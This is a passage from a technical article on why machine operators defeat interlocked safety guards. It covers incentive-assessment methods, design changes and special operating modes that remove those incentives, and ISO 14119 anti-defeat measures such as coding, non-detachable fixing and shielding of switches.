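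A manufacturer could dispute this, because DGUV reserves the "no" for tasks that are not possible at all without defeat, and the verdict can depend on how someone reads "possible". Apfeld and colleagues considered finding the position with edge probes, which would let the doors stay closed. But each mould would then need its own program, which was not worth writing for a one-off that took about five hours to machine, and the probes might not have been accurate enough. A manufacturer could argue that an uneconomic method is still possible, answer "yes", and go on to the benefits. Visibility and speed would presumably each get a double plus, and the verdict would fall from "high", the most serious in the matrix, to "present", which does not rule out the CE mark. "High" still seems the better answer, because the assessor should judge the machine as supplied, and this one apparently had no probes.

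Machining needs a separate row. It ran automatically behind closed doors, and the operator had little to gain from opening them, so this row might rate "low" or have one plus for visibility. But the actuator stayed in the switch, so the interlock was also disabled during the five hours of machining. Averaging the two rows would have understated the problem.

The machine complied with the standard for its type and would still have rated "high", so a designer can't rely on compliance to answer the questions in the matrix. A designer thinking only of general high-speed cutting might also never have listed the task of finding a zero point by hand inside an undercut, which mattered to this customer because of what the customer made.

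### Calculating the time saved

Of the eleven benefits, speed is the easiest to put a number on. A simple estimate is:

gain per shift = interventions per shift × (time with the safeguard − time without it)

Suppose an operator clears twelve jams in an eight-hour shift. With the interlock working, each jam takes 60 seconds, because the operator has to stop the machine, wait for the lock, clear the jam, close the door and restart. With the interlock defeated, each jam takes 10 seconds. Defeating it saves 12 × 50 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes, which is about 2% of the shift.

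A two per cent saving can still motivate an operator to defeat an interlock, despite the danger of moving machinery. The defeats in the 2006 study took about 12 minutes on average, so an operator who saves 10 minutes a shift would recover that time early in the second shift and gain from every shift after that. The operator also avoids twelve separate waits at a door each shift, which may matter more to them than the total time saved.

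The result is sensitive to the two times. Respondents in 2006 estimated that clearing a fault takes on average 59% longer with the safeguard working. At that rate, a jam that takes 60 seconds with the interlock would take about 38 without it, and defeat would save only four and a half minutes per shift. A designer should therefore time the task on a similar machine instead of guessing. The same calculation also helps compare designs. If a faster lock cut the 60 seconds to 30, the gain from defeat in the first example would drop from 10 minutes to 4.

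The estimate can help an assessor choose between + and ++ for speed, but it should not decide the verdict. Because it multiplies by frequency, it gives rare jobs very little weight. A monthly job that takes half an hour longer with the safeguard working adds an average of only a minute and a half per shift over twenty shifts, yet someone may well defeat the interlock for that job and leave it defeated. The estimate is also no use for the machining centre, where the operator could not have found the zero point in setting mode, however long the attempt.

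### The Montréal tool

The IFA matrix covers the machine and the work but not the company. Haghighi and two colleagues in Montréal adapted it into a tool for safety staff at companies that use machines, who can also see how managers and operators behave. The tool replaces the matrix's eleven benefits with Haghighi's list of 72 incentives. Some resemble the IFA benefits, such as poor visibility or the time it takes to use a safeguard. Others have no equivalent in the matrix, such as operators who forget to use the safeguard, easily obtained keys for defeating it, or managers who ignore the defeat.

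The user works through four steps in a spreadsheet, first listing the machine's activities and modes, then recording the current situation for each safeguard, including whether anyone is already bypassing it. Next, the user rates how strongly each incentive applies, on the same scale of 0, + and ++. The result is one of four probability levels: low, moderate, significant or high. Haghighi chose four because earlier research on risk estimation recommended at least four levels for a result. The same research recommended three to five levels for each factor behind the result.

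The team first tried the tool on five accident reports, including one on a knitting machine and one on an extruder. All five accidents involved bypassing, so the test could show whether the tool covered the causes but not whether it would have raised false alarms on other machines.

In the field trial that followed at the four Quebec companies, five safety practitioners assessed 37 activities on the 18 machines, with guidance from a member of the research team. According to Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, they found safeguards bypassed in 20 of those activities. The companies had chosen their main activities or ones where they suspected bypassing, so the count doesn't show how common bypassing is elsewhere.

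The trial's main result was a satisfaction score of 82%, the average share of "yes" answers to six questions, such as whether the tool was easy to use and whether its probability levels were accurate. Only four companies took part, so the score is based on at most 22 answers after excluding two unclear ones. It shows that the practitioners liked the tool, but it doesn't establish that the probability levels were accurate, because it records only their opinions. Their comments also led to clearer definitions and a better layout.

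In the detailed results, every safeguard that the practitioners recorded as bypassed was rated "significant" or "high", and every safeguard that had incentives but was not bypassed was rated "moderate", regardless of the number of incentives. At one company, a light curtain on a press had 40 incentives during preventive maintenance and was rated "moderate", while at another, fixed guards with only two incentives were rated "significant" because people were already removing them. These ratings are a reasonable guide to what to fix first. The more basic problem is that Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah call the levels probabilities of bypassing, although for the upper two levels the user has already entered that the safeguard is bypassed.

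One of the four companies built machines for customers and tried the tool on a bagging machine and a robot cell of its own. The practitioners found it less practical there than on machines in use, probably because it requires information about operators and managers whom a manufacturer may never meet. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah suggest using the IFA matrix during design and their own tool afterwards, then reporting the results back to the designer.

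### How an assessment can go wrong

The task list is the weakest point of both methods, because a missing task produces no row and so no warning. Some tasks are missing because the buyer never mentioned them, and others because they only arise once the machine is in use. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), a guidance sheet, states that machines running outside their specification tend to break down more, which encourages defeat. An assessment that assumes the specified material would miss the extra fault clearing. The guidance tells manufacturers to repeat the check as the design develops and to watch for defeat on machines they have sold.

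Assessors also leave operators out. The method depends on someone who knows the work, but a machine still being designed has no operators, and the designer may be tempted to answer for them. DGUV recommends involving a future operator, and an operator of the previous model would be a good substitute. For the purchase of a machine, Otto lists operators, setters, maintenance staff and a safety specialist as the people to involve. They may well disagree, since a door that never bothers the operator can be a daily nuisance to the setter. In the Quebec trial, practitioners warned that results would be subjective if safety staff assessed machines they did not operate.

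Operators may not answer honestly when consulted. If their employer asks what they would gain by defeating an interlock, they have an obvious reason to say "nothing", especially if someone has already defeated it. The IFA's question should help because it is about advantages in general and doesn't require anyone to confess. Asking what makes the job slow or awkward before mentioning safeguards would also help.

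Rare tasks are easy to leave out of the assessment because they seem unimportant. DGUV insists that it makes no difference whether people do a task often or very seldom, because a defeat made for a rare intervention can become permanent. Operators on every shift then benefit from it, including those who would never have bothered to defeat the interlock themselves.

Finally, an assessor can choose ratings that produce the verdict they want. Any incentive means extra work for the manufacturer, and a high one keeps the machine off the market. No measurement defines the boundaries between 0 and + or between + and ++, so a designer short of time can rate a slight benefit as none without writing anything plainly false. The report exported from the web application at least gives a buyer something to challenge. A stronger check would be to have the customer's operators rate the machine before they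 see the manufacturer's ratings.

### Whether the ratings predict defeat

In 2020, seven years after ISO put the IFA matrix in an annex, Haghighi reported finding no sign in the literature that anyone had tested or validated it. A test would have to check whether different assessors give the same machine the same rating, and whether machines with high ratings have more defeated safeguards than machines with low ratings.

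The Quebec trial did not fill either gap. The practitioners assessed machines in their own companies, and the published results do not compare independent ratings of the same machine, though they give some reason to expect that such ratings would differ. At one company, every safeguard assessed had at least nine incentives and many had more than thirty, while at another most had only two. The companies and their machines may have differed that much, or one assessor may have ticked everything that might apply and another only the main cause. The researchers also did not return later to check whether the safeguards with moderate ratings had been defeated.

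Citing the 2006 report, DGUV states that the probability of defeating an unsuitable safeguard is directly proportional to the benefit of defeating it. The general idea is plausible, but the report can't support a claim that precise. Its detailed questionnaires covered only machines with a defeated safeguard, so they can't show how often people leave an equally annoying safeguard alone.

DGUV's explanation of the lowest rating also makes the matrix hard to prove wrong. If someone defeats a safeguard with a low rating, DGUV concludes that poor machine design was not the cause. That may be true, but the assessor may also have missed a task or rated a benefit too low, and a manufacturer who accepts DGUV's conclusion has no reason to check for these errors.

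A proper test would not be very difficult. Two or more people could independently rate the same new machines, and inspectors could make unannounced visits a year or two later to check the switches. The sample would need to include many machines with low ratings, and the researchers would have to count any defeat on those machines as a failed prediction, whatever the company's culture.

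## Removing the incentive through operating modes and machine design

When an assessment finds an incentive to defeat an interlock, the designer looks for a change to the machine or an alternative operating mode that would remove the incentive. ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment and machine design, sets an order for reducing any risk: design changes first, then safeguards, then warnings and instructions. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, applies the same order to defeat. If the designer removes a hazard, the machine may not need a safeguard there, so there would be none to defeat.

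For an interlocked door, this suggests trying four things in turn:

1. make it unnecessary to open the door
2. move the view or the adjustment point outside the guard
3. shorten the stop and the restart
4. provide a mode in which a person can do the task safely with the door open

Enclosing more of a machine can increase the incentive to defeat its interlocks. Apfeld and colleagues suspect that manufacturers who were unsure how to comply with the EU's Machinery Directive, binding from 1995, enclosed their machines more fully and so gave operators new reasons to defeat the interlocks. They cite the large number of machines with defeated interlocks built since 1995, but this is weak evidence because many of the machines in use by 2004 were probably built since 1995 anyway.

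### Avoiding the intervention

A machine that jams less often gives its operator fewer reasons to open the door. The draft revision of ISO 12100 lists reliable equipment and automated loading and unloading as design measures, ahead of the clauses on guards. DGUV tells manufacturers to allow for variations in the material and the surroundings, which might mean testing a packaging machine with damp cardboard as well as perfect samples. Where pallets have to enter the guarded area, the control system can suspend the light curtain's protective function while each one passes, so the machine doesn't have to stop.

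Automating a manual step works best for large batches. On the CNC lathe in the 2006 study, a program could in some cases have bored out the chuck jaws with the door closed. If such a program takes an hour to write, it adds about seven seconds per part to a batch of 500, but an hour to a single part made on its own. Edge probes on the machining centre that reworked moulds would have had the same drawback.

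### Moving the view or the adjustment outside the guard

The Machinery Directive requires guards to obstruct the view of the process as little as possible, and adjustment and maintenance points to be outside danger zones. In its checklist for manufacturers, DGUV asks whether the operator can see the process despite chips, dust and coolant, and suggests deflectors or extraction to keep them out of the line of sight. It also asks whether the built-in lighting works when the machine is off.

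The lathe's window gave a poor view of the work, and Apfeld and colleagues add that the lighting inside such machines is often inadequate. A better lamp is worth trying first because it costs much less than a new operating mode. But the right fix depends on the cause of the poor view. If coolant hides the workpiece, a deflector might help but a bigger window will not.

A camera can sometimes replace a direct view. For the machining centre, Apfeld and colleagues thought a camera worth investigating but warned that it could get dirty and would not show depth. Cameras have improved since 2006. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2018), a leaflet on watching a machine at work with its guard open, tells manufacturers to consider video cameras before they offer such a mode. It also suggests structure-borne sound sensors, which detect vibrations in the machine and could indicate when a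 tool touches the workpiece.

### Shortening the stop and the restart

If someone does have to reach inside, the designer can still shorten the delay the interlock causes. Part of the delay is waiting for the machine to run down and the lock to release, but the restart can take longer. DGUV asks manufacturers whether work can resume immediately after access, whether the workpiece is still usable, and whether one area of the machine can be shut down on its own.

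Some machines lose their reference point, the known position from which the control system measures movement, if someone opens the door mid-cycle. DGUV recommends guard locking for these machines where necessary, because it can keep the door closed until the machine has stopped in an orderly way. A lock that makes the operator wait a few seconds may save several minutes of restarting, and so reduce the overall incentive to defeat the interlock.

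Another option is a drive with a "safe operating stop", which keeps the motor powered and checks that it does not move. The axis holds its position, so the machine can continue from there. Apfeld and colleagues report that such drives were already available in 2006, but that manufacturers often left them out because of their cost or because the designer did not know about them. The component maker Pilz suggests on its web page *Protection against manipulation* that a light grid replace a safety gate where that is more suitable. The operator then has nothing to open or close, but a light grid can't stop flying chips, and the machine must stop before a hand can reach the hazard.

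In the earlier example of twelve jams per shift, defeating the interlock cut the time to clear each jam from 60 seconds to 10, which saved 10 minutes per shift. If a faster stop and restart reduces the 60 seconds to 20, defeating the interlock saves only 12 × (20 − 10) = 120 seconds, or 2 minutes. Reducing the number of jams also reduces the time saved, as the table shows.

| Change to the machine | Jams per shift | Time per jam with the interlock | Gain from defeat per shift |
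|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 s | 10 min |
| Faster stop and restart | 12 | 20 s | 2 min |
| Fewer jams | 4 | 60 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Both | 4 | 20 s | 40 s |

If a defeat saved only 2 minutes per shift, an operator would need six shifts, instead of just over one, to recover the 12 minutes that the average defeat took in the 2006 study. The faster restart also gives operators who never defeat an interlock 8 more minutes of production per shift. A manufacturer can use this argument with a buyer who does not want to pay for better locks and drives.

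A faster restart reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. Defeat still saves time, so the incentive would still count as "present" in the IFA's matrix. Someone carrying a spare actuator tongue can defeat a switch in seconds and gain from it on the same shift. A faster restart doesn't help if the machine has to move while the person watches or works on it.

### What replaces the closed door

DGUV's examples of setting tasks include feeding a web of material into a machine and bringing a tool up to a hidden part of the workpiece. For fault finding, a fitter may need to see the movement during which the machine stops. Many manufacturers' instructions require the machine to be at a standstill for jobs outside regular operation. According to DGUV, people then often do these jobs on a running machine with the safeguard defeated, because that is faster or more thorough.

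DGUV's 2021 guidance sheet on defeat cites two clauses of ISO 12100 for the rule that safeguards must not unnecessarily hinder the intended work. DGUV concludes that the manufacturer must provide modes for setting, maintenance and fault finding that make defeat unnecessary. The Machinery Directive sets out what such a mode has to do. If a machine must run with a guard open, selecting the mode must have four effects at once:

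- it disables all other modes
- dangerous movements happen only while someone holds down a control
- they happen only under conditions of reduced risk, without setting off further movements in a sequence
- nobody can start a dangerous movement by touching one of the machine's sensors, whether deliberately or by accident

ISO 12100 has a very similar list. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the directive requires other protective measures that make the person's work area safe.

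The main way to reduce the risk is to reduce the speed. The surface of a workpiece 100 mm across moves at about 0.26 metres per second at 50 revolutions per minute and 5.2 metres per second at 1,000. Because the energy of a rotating part increases with the square of its speed, the workpiece has 400 times as much energy at the higher speed. A person has some chance of pulling a hand away at the lower speed but almost none at the higher one.

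Limited movement also protects people. In inching operation, for example, the machine moves a little at a time, so the person knows what will move and how far. A fitter can find a fault by stepping through a cycle until it fails. Inching also prevents surprises such as a tool changer swinging into the space where someone is leaning.

An enabling device stops the machine's movement when the person holding it lets go. Many also stop it if the person grips harder, as people tend to do when startled. The device protects the person holding it, but a colleague beside the open door has to rely on that person's attention.

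The control system also has to restrict who can choose the mode. DGUV's *Sicherheitsbezogene Betriebsarten an spanenden Werkzeugmaschinen der Metallbearbeitung* (2021), a guidance sheet on operating modes for machine tools, divides this into three parts. An access system, such as a key or password, checks that the person is authorised. A selection system lets them choose a mode, and an activation system passes the choice to the safety-related controls. Only one mode may be active at a time, and riskier modes require better-qualified users. DGUV recommends that the machine display any missing condition, such as a key. This may stop an operator from assuming that the mode is broken and using a spare actuator tongue to defeat the interlock.

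On machining centres, setting is mode 2 and manual intervention is mode 3. Apfeld and colleagues describe mode 3 as manual movement with the guard open, at reduced speed and with an enabling button. In their mould example, the operator could have used mode 3 to find the zero point and then closed the doors for the five hours of machining, if the permitted speed was high enough for the cutter. The machine did not have mode 3, and retrofitting it would have required a new control system. They write that the company should have asked for mode 3 when ordering the machine to keep the cost down.

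Cost is sometimes the only obstacle to a retrofit. A company that substantially modifies a machine may take on the manufacturer's legal duties, which could deter it from adding a mode. But according to DGUV, adding a mode that lowers the risk does not normally count as a substantial modification. DGUV gives the example of a machine that has no setting mode, so people have to set it in automatic mode with a safeguard defeated.

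### The CNC lathe

A setting mode does not remove the incentive to defeat an interlock if the work cannot be done within the mode's limits. The lathe in the 2006 study had automatic and setting modes, a full enclosure and an interlocked door. Someone had unscrewed the tongue from the door and left it in the switch, so the lathe could make any movement at full speed with the door open.

The manual jobs needed far more than the 50 revolutions per minute that the European standards allowed in setting mode. Scratching the workpiece with the tool at a lower speed could damage the tool. Apfeld and colleagues blame the standards more than the manufacturer, and conclude that the safety concept was not suited to practice. Because the lathe standards of the time had no suitable special mode, they advised companies to modify a lathe only together with their accident insurer or its expert committee.

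Apfeld and colleagues propose special modes like those on machining centres, combined with switches that are harder to defeat. Polishing with emery cloth is the most difficult case, because the operator holds the emery board with both hands and can't also hold an enabling device. They believe that sensible limits on movement and additional organisational measures could still make the job safe enough. This is their least convincing proposal, since the operator's hands would be next to a part turning at 1,000 revolutions per minute, with no control that stops it when the operator lets go.

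They add that the solution is often a different machine, a manually controlled lathe with some automatic functions. In that case the incentive to defeat the interlock began with the purchase. For example, a company that does a lot of polishing and one-off fitting may have bought a machine intended for continuous production behind a closed door.

### Process observation

Process observation (mode 4) goes further than setting or manual intervention by letting an operator watch an automatic process for a time with the guard open and without holding an enabling device. DGUV gives two main reasons for this mode. The standard's speed limits may be too low for the task, or the task may take too long for anyone to keep holding the device. Letting go partway through a cut can also damage the workpiece or the machine.

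The process observation mode came out of the same concern about defeat as the 2006 study. According to Apfeld and colleagues, the problem of defeat reached the standards committees in 2003, and the first result was that the European standards for machining centres and milling machines included process observation. *"Process observation" operating mode*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standards work, dates the criteria for the mode to a DGUV leaflet of 2009. But Apfeld and colleagues had already reprinted a leaflet with the same title in 2006. The criteria later went into the standard for integrated manufacturing systems, and KAN reports that some machine-specific standards now call the mode "extended operating mode 3".

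DGUV's nine criteria begin with the customer asking to get closer to the process. The manufacturer checks whether the existing modes, or aids such as cameras, would be enough. If not, the customer has to show that the mode is unavoidable. Acceptable reasons include castings with widely varying dimensions, cuts on hidden contours, and removing hundredths of a millimetre. The two companies must discuss this in person, because DGUV does not accept a form with ticked boxes as evidence.

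The manufacturer then assesses the additional risks and limits what the machine can do in the mode. DGUV's suggestions include:

- speeds and travel no greater than the task needs
- no power to axes that the task does not use
- no automatic tool or pallet changes
- no high-pressure coolant or open chip conveyor
- a manual start each time the spindle has stopped
- an emergency stop within easy reach
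- a separate key switch or equivalent

If the remaining risk is too high, the customer must provide further measures, such as specially qualified staff, regular documented instruction, and safety glasses. A customer that can't do this is not allowed to have the mode. Finally, the manufacturer records the reasons for the mode, the permitted use and the foreseeable misuse in the operating instructions.

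The later edition, DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2023), states that the Machinery Directive expressly allows this approach. But without an enabling device, the mode does not meet the directive's condition that someone holds down a control, so it has to rely on the directive's alternative of making the work area safe by other measures. DGUV also cites the directive's general principle that a manufacturer must come as close to the safety objectives as possible if the state of the art does not allow full compliance. This suggests that DGUV does not expect the mode to be as safe as the ordinary ones, and explains why it requires proof of need.

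### Whether a special mode becomes a licensed bypass

One objection to process observation mode is that it does the same thing as a tongue in the switch, but with the manufacturer's approval. Apfeld and colleagues partly agree, writing that the mode achieves almost the same goal as defeat "legally" and that companies often misuse it. Without discipline from operators and supervisors, it soon becomes the only mode anyone uses, even for work they could do with the door closed. KAN calls it a last resort for similar reasons, and adds that it depends on managers acting against violations.

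Whether the mode reduces the overall risk depends on which work it replaces. Suppose an hour in the mode is one fifth as dangerous as an hour with the interlock defeated, and working with the door closed carries no comparable risk. The mode then reduces the overall risk if, for each hour of defeat it replaces, people also use it for less than four hours of work they would otherwise have done with the door closed. If the mode is half as dangerous as defeat, the limit is one hour. Nobody seems to have measured either the relative danger or how much closed-door work moves into the mode, but the calculation shows why a manufacturer should restrict both what the mode allows and how long people stay in it.

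Restricting what the machine can do is the most reliable protection because it does not depend on anyone's discipline. Without automatic tool changes, process observation mode is nearly useless for producing parts that need six tools. The restriction works less well for a job that needs only one. If the mould in the earlier example had needed a single cutter, the operator could have left the machine in process observation for all five hours.

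A time limit would address this. ISO's 2007 amendment named time limitation as one way to counter defeat through the wider system, though it did not apply it specifically to special modes. DGUV's nine criteria restrict the mode to necessary use but do not include a timer. A control system could end the mode after 15 minutes and require the operator to select it again. The system would have to wait for a safe point in the process, since a sudden stop could ruin the workpiece. The limit would also have to suit the job, because operators would have a new reason to defeat the interlock if the mode expired every few minutes during a long cut.

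How well a key restricts mode selection depends on the company's habits. In the cases examined for the 2006 study, the key or code for choosing the mode was available on 55% of the machines and unavailable on 13%, with no answer for the rest. DGUV reports that people in some companies seldom or never remove the mechanical key, so anyone who walks past can select the mode. It recommends electronic access tied to individuals, which should help unless people lend each other their tags. DGUV also forbids bridging safeguards without additional protection, even with hidden key switches supplied by the manufacturer.

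A company could detect a mode that people leave on by logging how many hours a machine spends in each mode and comparing them with the need the customer described when ordering. The operating mode is already among the standard data that a machine tool can report to other software. For example, OPC Foundation's *MachineOperationMode* has codes for manual, automatic, setup, and automatic with manual intervention. DGUV's guidance on process observation and mode selection does not call for such a log. Managers would also have to use the log carefully, because operators who expect punishment for long hours in the mode may go back to using the spare tongue, and the log would then show the door as closed even when it was open.

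Making the mode too restrictive is also a risk. In the 2006 study, people had defeated safeguards outside automatic operation on 19 machines that already had a safe provision for manual work. Seven were machining centres, where the main complaint was poor visibility, and five were presses, where the main complaint was slow working. DGUV's approach of setting the speed limit by what each task needs is better in this respect than a single limit for all tasks, such as the lathe's 50 revolutions per minute.

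### Evidence that added modes reduce defeat

No before-and-after study appears to have tested whether adding an operating mode reduces defeat. The 2006 cases can't show this either, because they include only machines with a defeated safeguard.

DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, the German edition of the 2020 to 2022 survey, reports that 72.4% of respondents thought "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machines, were particularly effective against defeat. The figures were 53.5% for safeguards that are harder to defeat, 41.5% for more ergonomic ones, and 29.3% for machines needing less maintenance. DGUV gives no separate figure for operating modes, but it partly attributes the high rate of defeat during fault finding and setting to missing or inadequate modes.

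A fall in defeat on metalworking machines since 2006 would be only weak evidence in favour of the new modes, because it could have other causes, such as better switches or stricter supervision. The later survey gives a figure of 39.6% for wood and metalworking in its English edition but 29.6% in its German edition. The first figure suggests no improvement since 2006 and the second suggests some, though neither is directly comparable with the earlier result.

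The case for adding a mode is strongest where the task is impossible without one, as on the machining centre. Where the safeguard only slows a task, operators may or may not prefer a new mode to leaving the tongue in the switch. A company that retrofits a mode would have to check its switches before and afterwards to find out.

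## Making defeat harder when an incentive remains

A faster restart or a better window may still leave some incentive to defeat an interlock, and the designer then has to add measures against defeat itself. Apfeld (2014), in *Überwachung von Schutztüren an Maschinen*, divides the task into preventing defeat through good design, making it harder, and detecting it. The added measures do the last two and leave the incentive unchanged.

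*The way through the standard*, a guide from the German switch maker Euchner, concedes that no technical measure can prevent defeat altogether, because people can always find a way past a guard. The designer only has to address foreseeable defeat.

The basic measures already give some protection. According to IDEC's *Group safety standard ISO14119:2013*, an explanation from another switch maker, nobody should be able to loosen the switch or actuator without a tool, and a coin or nail file does not count. Euchner says that people will always have a motive to disable a safety device that works unreliably. Mounting a switch so that it stays aligned therefore also reduces the incentive to defeat it.

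### What each measure prevents

People usually defeat a switch at the door with either a substitute actuator or the guard's own. Using the guard's own actuator was the most common method in the 2006 study.

Non-detachable fixing prevents people from removing the original actuator. In 2007, ISO gave welding, riveting, glue, one-way screws and drilled screw heads as examples. A tongue riveted to the lathe's door can't hold the switch closed while the door is open, but the rivets don't prevent someone from using a spare tongue from the stores.

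Coding prevents the use of an actuator with a different code, but the original still works after someone takes it off the door, and so does a spare with the same code. If a designer attaches the tag of a highly coded switch with ordinary screws, someone can still remove it and use it to defeat the interlock, which was the most common method in 2006.

Mounting the switch out of reach, shielding it or hiding it keeps people away from it while the guard is open, whether they would use a spare actuator or an improvised object. In ISO's 2007 drawing of a sliding guard, a fixed cover protects the switch. On a hinged guard, the open door can block access to the sensor. IDEC advises checking these measures once the machine is installed, presumably because a platform or a neighbouring machine can bring a high switch within reach.

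The switch must still be accessible for maintenance and checks, which limits how well a designer can hide it. Hiding it also makes defeat harder to detect, a drawback the manufacturers' guides do not mention. An inspector can easily see a spare tongue in an exposed switch, but would have to remove a cover to find one in a hidden switch.

Status monitoring and cyclic testing detect defeat after it has happened. According to ISO's 2007 amendment, the signals of a defeated interlock stop changing. If an operator has to open the lathe's door after every part, the door signal should change once per cycle. Apfeld suggests that the control system could keep the machine from running if the signal does not change. With a five-minute cycle, it would detect a defeat within about five minutes. The check is much less useful on a door that nobody opens for weeks, because a closed door and a defeated switch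 then give the same signal.

Görnemann reports that, for doors people rarely open, the 2013 edition required any manual function tests the machine needs to be done at least monthly for safety functions at the highest reliability level, and at least yearly for systems with duplicated channels at the next level down. These tests are meant to find component faults, but they would also reveal some defeats. With yearly tests, a defeated interlock could go unnoticed for most of a year.

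A second interlock on the same guard lets the control system check the two signals against each other, so a person has to defeat both interlocks in a consistent way. According to Görnemann, safety functions at the highest reliability level generally need two interlocks anyway, so this measure may cost little extra on the most dangerous machines.

Connecting the switches of several doors in series, as manufacturers often do to save on safety relays, can weaken the comparison. Apfeld explains that if the relay detects a conflict at one door, opening and closing another door can clear the fault, and the machine will start again. He is discussing faulty switches, but the wiring would affect a check for defeat in the same way. Evaluating each door separately avoids the problem.

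### How much protection coding gives

The levels of coding differ greatly in how likely it is that another actuator will fit. Suppose a workshop has 30 other actuators for the same model of switch, on doors or in the stores, and the maker has distributed N codes evenly and at random. The chance that at least one of them has the right code is:

1 − (1 − 1/N)³⁰

With 9 codes, the top of the low level, the chance is about 97%. It falls to 26% with 100 codes and 3% with 1,000. The medium level, which starts at 10 codes, therefore ranges from almost no protection to quite good protection.

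The calculation assumes that the maker actually mixes the codes. Apfeld stresses that a possible code counts only if the maker uses it. *Principles for the testing and certification of Trapped key interlocking systems* (2025), from the German certification body ETEM Test, requires a sufficient statistical mix of codes in the products delivered.

The switch also has to read the code. Euchner sells "unicode" switches, which learn one tag, and "multicode" switches, which use the same tags but read only the part that is identical in all of them. A multicode switch accepts any of the tags, so Euchner classes it as low coded. The 2013 definitions counted only the actuator's codes, so a less careful maker could have called it high coded. The 2024 definitions close this gap.

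The trade magazine SHP classes magnetic reed switches and re-programmable RFID types as low coded, trapped keys and limited RFID systems as medium coded, and uniquely coded RFID as high coded. Euchner states that medium coding is unknown among interlocking devices. Both may be roughly right if Euchner means only switches with separate actuators. Görnemann reports that the committee consulted a range of manufacturers when it set the limits.

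### The 2013 table of additional measures

The 2013 edition combines these measures in a table, which Görnemann reproduces. Below, "access or monitoring measure" means at least one of four alternatives: mounting out of reach, shielding, hidden mounting, and status monitoring or cyclic testing.

| Interlock | Mandatory non-detachable fixing | Access or monitoring measure |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (except hinge switches) and Type 3 | none | at least one |
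| Type 1 hinge switches | switch and actuator | not required |
| Types 2 and 4, low or medium coding | actuator | at least one |
| Types 2 and 4, high coding | actuator | not required |
| Trapped-key systems, medium or high coding | switch and actuator | not required |

A second interlock with a plausibility check is recommended but never required. All the requirements are minimums, and the risk assessment may call for more than one of the alternatives.

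What a person could use to defeat the switch explains the measures in the table. If many objects would work, as with an uncoded sensor, fixing the guard's own actuator in place achieves little, and the designer has to restrict access to the switch or monitor it. Fixing the actuator is enough when nothing else would operate the switch. A switch with low coding needs both kinds of measure because a person could use either the original actuator or a spare.

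ISO 14119 requires the same measures against defeat for medium-coded Type 2 and Type 4 switches as for low-coded ones. This is reasonable for a switch with 10 possible codes but harsh for one with 1,000, because a switch with 1,001 would not need an access or monitoring measure.

The table also lists monitoring as an alternative to restricting access. Monitoring stops the machine only after the interlock has been defeated, and only if the door signal changes often enough to reveal the defeat. A cover makes the interlock harder to defeat in the first place, and is the better choice for a door that people seldom open.

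### Three switches on the same door

Suppose the lathe has a setting mode that suits most jobs, but operators would still save a little time by working with the door open. The designer is choosing between an uncoded proximity switch, a tongue switch with low coding and a highly coded RFID switch.

The proximity switch detects the metal edge of the door, so there may be no separate actuator to fasten. Görnemann warns that ordinary proximity switches are not designed for safety applications, and that the designer must take extra care over faults that could disable them. To make defeat harder, the table requires at least one access or monitoring measure. The designer could set the sensor inside the frame behind a fixed cover, so only the door can get close enough to operate it.

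Monitoring alone would satisfy the table for this switch but probably not the whole standard. The basic measures allow a Type 3 device only if nobody could foreseeably defeat it, and an exposed door sensor hardly meets that condition where there is a known incentive to defeat it. Euchner's guide treats covered mounting or a similar measure as necessary for Type 3 devices even when there is no incentive.

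The designer must fix the tongue of a tongue switch permanently to the door and also either restrict access to the switch or monitor it. For its own switches with low or medium coding, Pilz likewise lists permanent attachment together with either an out-of-reach or concealed position or electronic monitoring of the actuator's identity. In the 2006 figures, 71 cases involved a removed tongue, another object or a spare. Permanent attachment alone would have blocked the method used in 40 of them, but some of those 40 people would no doubt have looked for a spare instead, so the tongue switch also needs a cover or a check on its signal.

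The RFID switch needs only a non-detachable tag. Other tags of the same model will not operate it, and neither will a piece of metal. Euchner calls this the simplest solution, and the designer does not have to find room for a cover. But it works only if nobody has a duplicate of the tag. If maintenance staff can teach the switch to accept a new tag, the company also has to control who may do this. Under SHP's classification, a re-programmable switch has only low coding and would also need an access or monitoring measure.

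### Advice from companies that sell switches

Most free explanations of these rules come from companies that make interlock switches, including Euchner, Pilz, IDEC and Görnemann's employer, SICK. The full standard costs money, so many designers probably learn the table from a supplier.

The suppliers' accounts of the requirements largely agree. Pilz and Euchner both report that a highly coded switch needs only a permanently attached actuator, as in Görnemann's table. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect what they emphasise than how they report the requirements. The solution Euchner calls "simplest" is one of its own product lines, and Euchner points out that its actuators come with safety screws. Pilz organises its advice by product and states that some of its devices need no measures. The way those devices are built may justify this, but a designer should ask for the reasoning.

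Euchner also writes that manufacturers have, in most cases, already taken the design measures that make a machine easier to operate. Many machines in the 2006 study had no safe provision for manual work, which suggests otherwise, though all of those machines had defeated safeguards and may not be typical. A designer who accepts Euchner's assumption may choose a switch without first looking for a better design.

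### Non-detachable fixing and the 2024 edition

The consultancy IBF Solutions reports in *New edition of standards for safeguards* that the standard grew from 78 pages to 123 in the draft of the 2024 edition. The ISO foreword mentions an "improved and renamed" table, probably the one with the additional measures. The 2013 table is still a good guide to the reasoning, but a designer working to the 2024 edition needs to check each requirement against the new text.

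IDEC's summary of the 2013 edition already includes two requirements that IBF presents as new. One is that designers must consider foreseeable defeat when they arrange the switches, and the other is that a switch must not serve as a mechanical stop unless it is intended for that.

Of the revision's changes, the definition of "non-detachable" may have the most practical effect. Fortress Safety reported that a draft defined the term and ruled out security screws, which have unusual heads that ordinary screwdrivers don't fit. There is a good argument for excluding them, because the published definition of defeat includes removing an actuator with readily available tools, and anyone can now buy the bits for many security screws cheaply.

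It is unclear whether the final text kept the ban. The foreword does not list it among the main changes. ETEM Test's principles of November 2025, which refer to the new German edition, still accept one-way screws "or screws with a comparable protective function" for the actuators of trapped-key systems. This is only weak evidence that the ban was dropped. ETEM Test describes the changes from its previous version as editorial adjustments and an updated reference to the standard, so the wording on screws may have been carried over.

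A designer who wants to comply under either reading can rivet or weld the actuator, but a damaged actuator then takes longer to replace. Until it is replaced, the machine either stands idle or runs without its interlock.

### Trapped keys

A second copy of the key removes the protection that a trapped-key system gives, so the measures against defeat are mainly about controlling keys.

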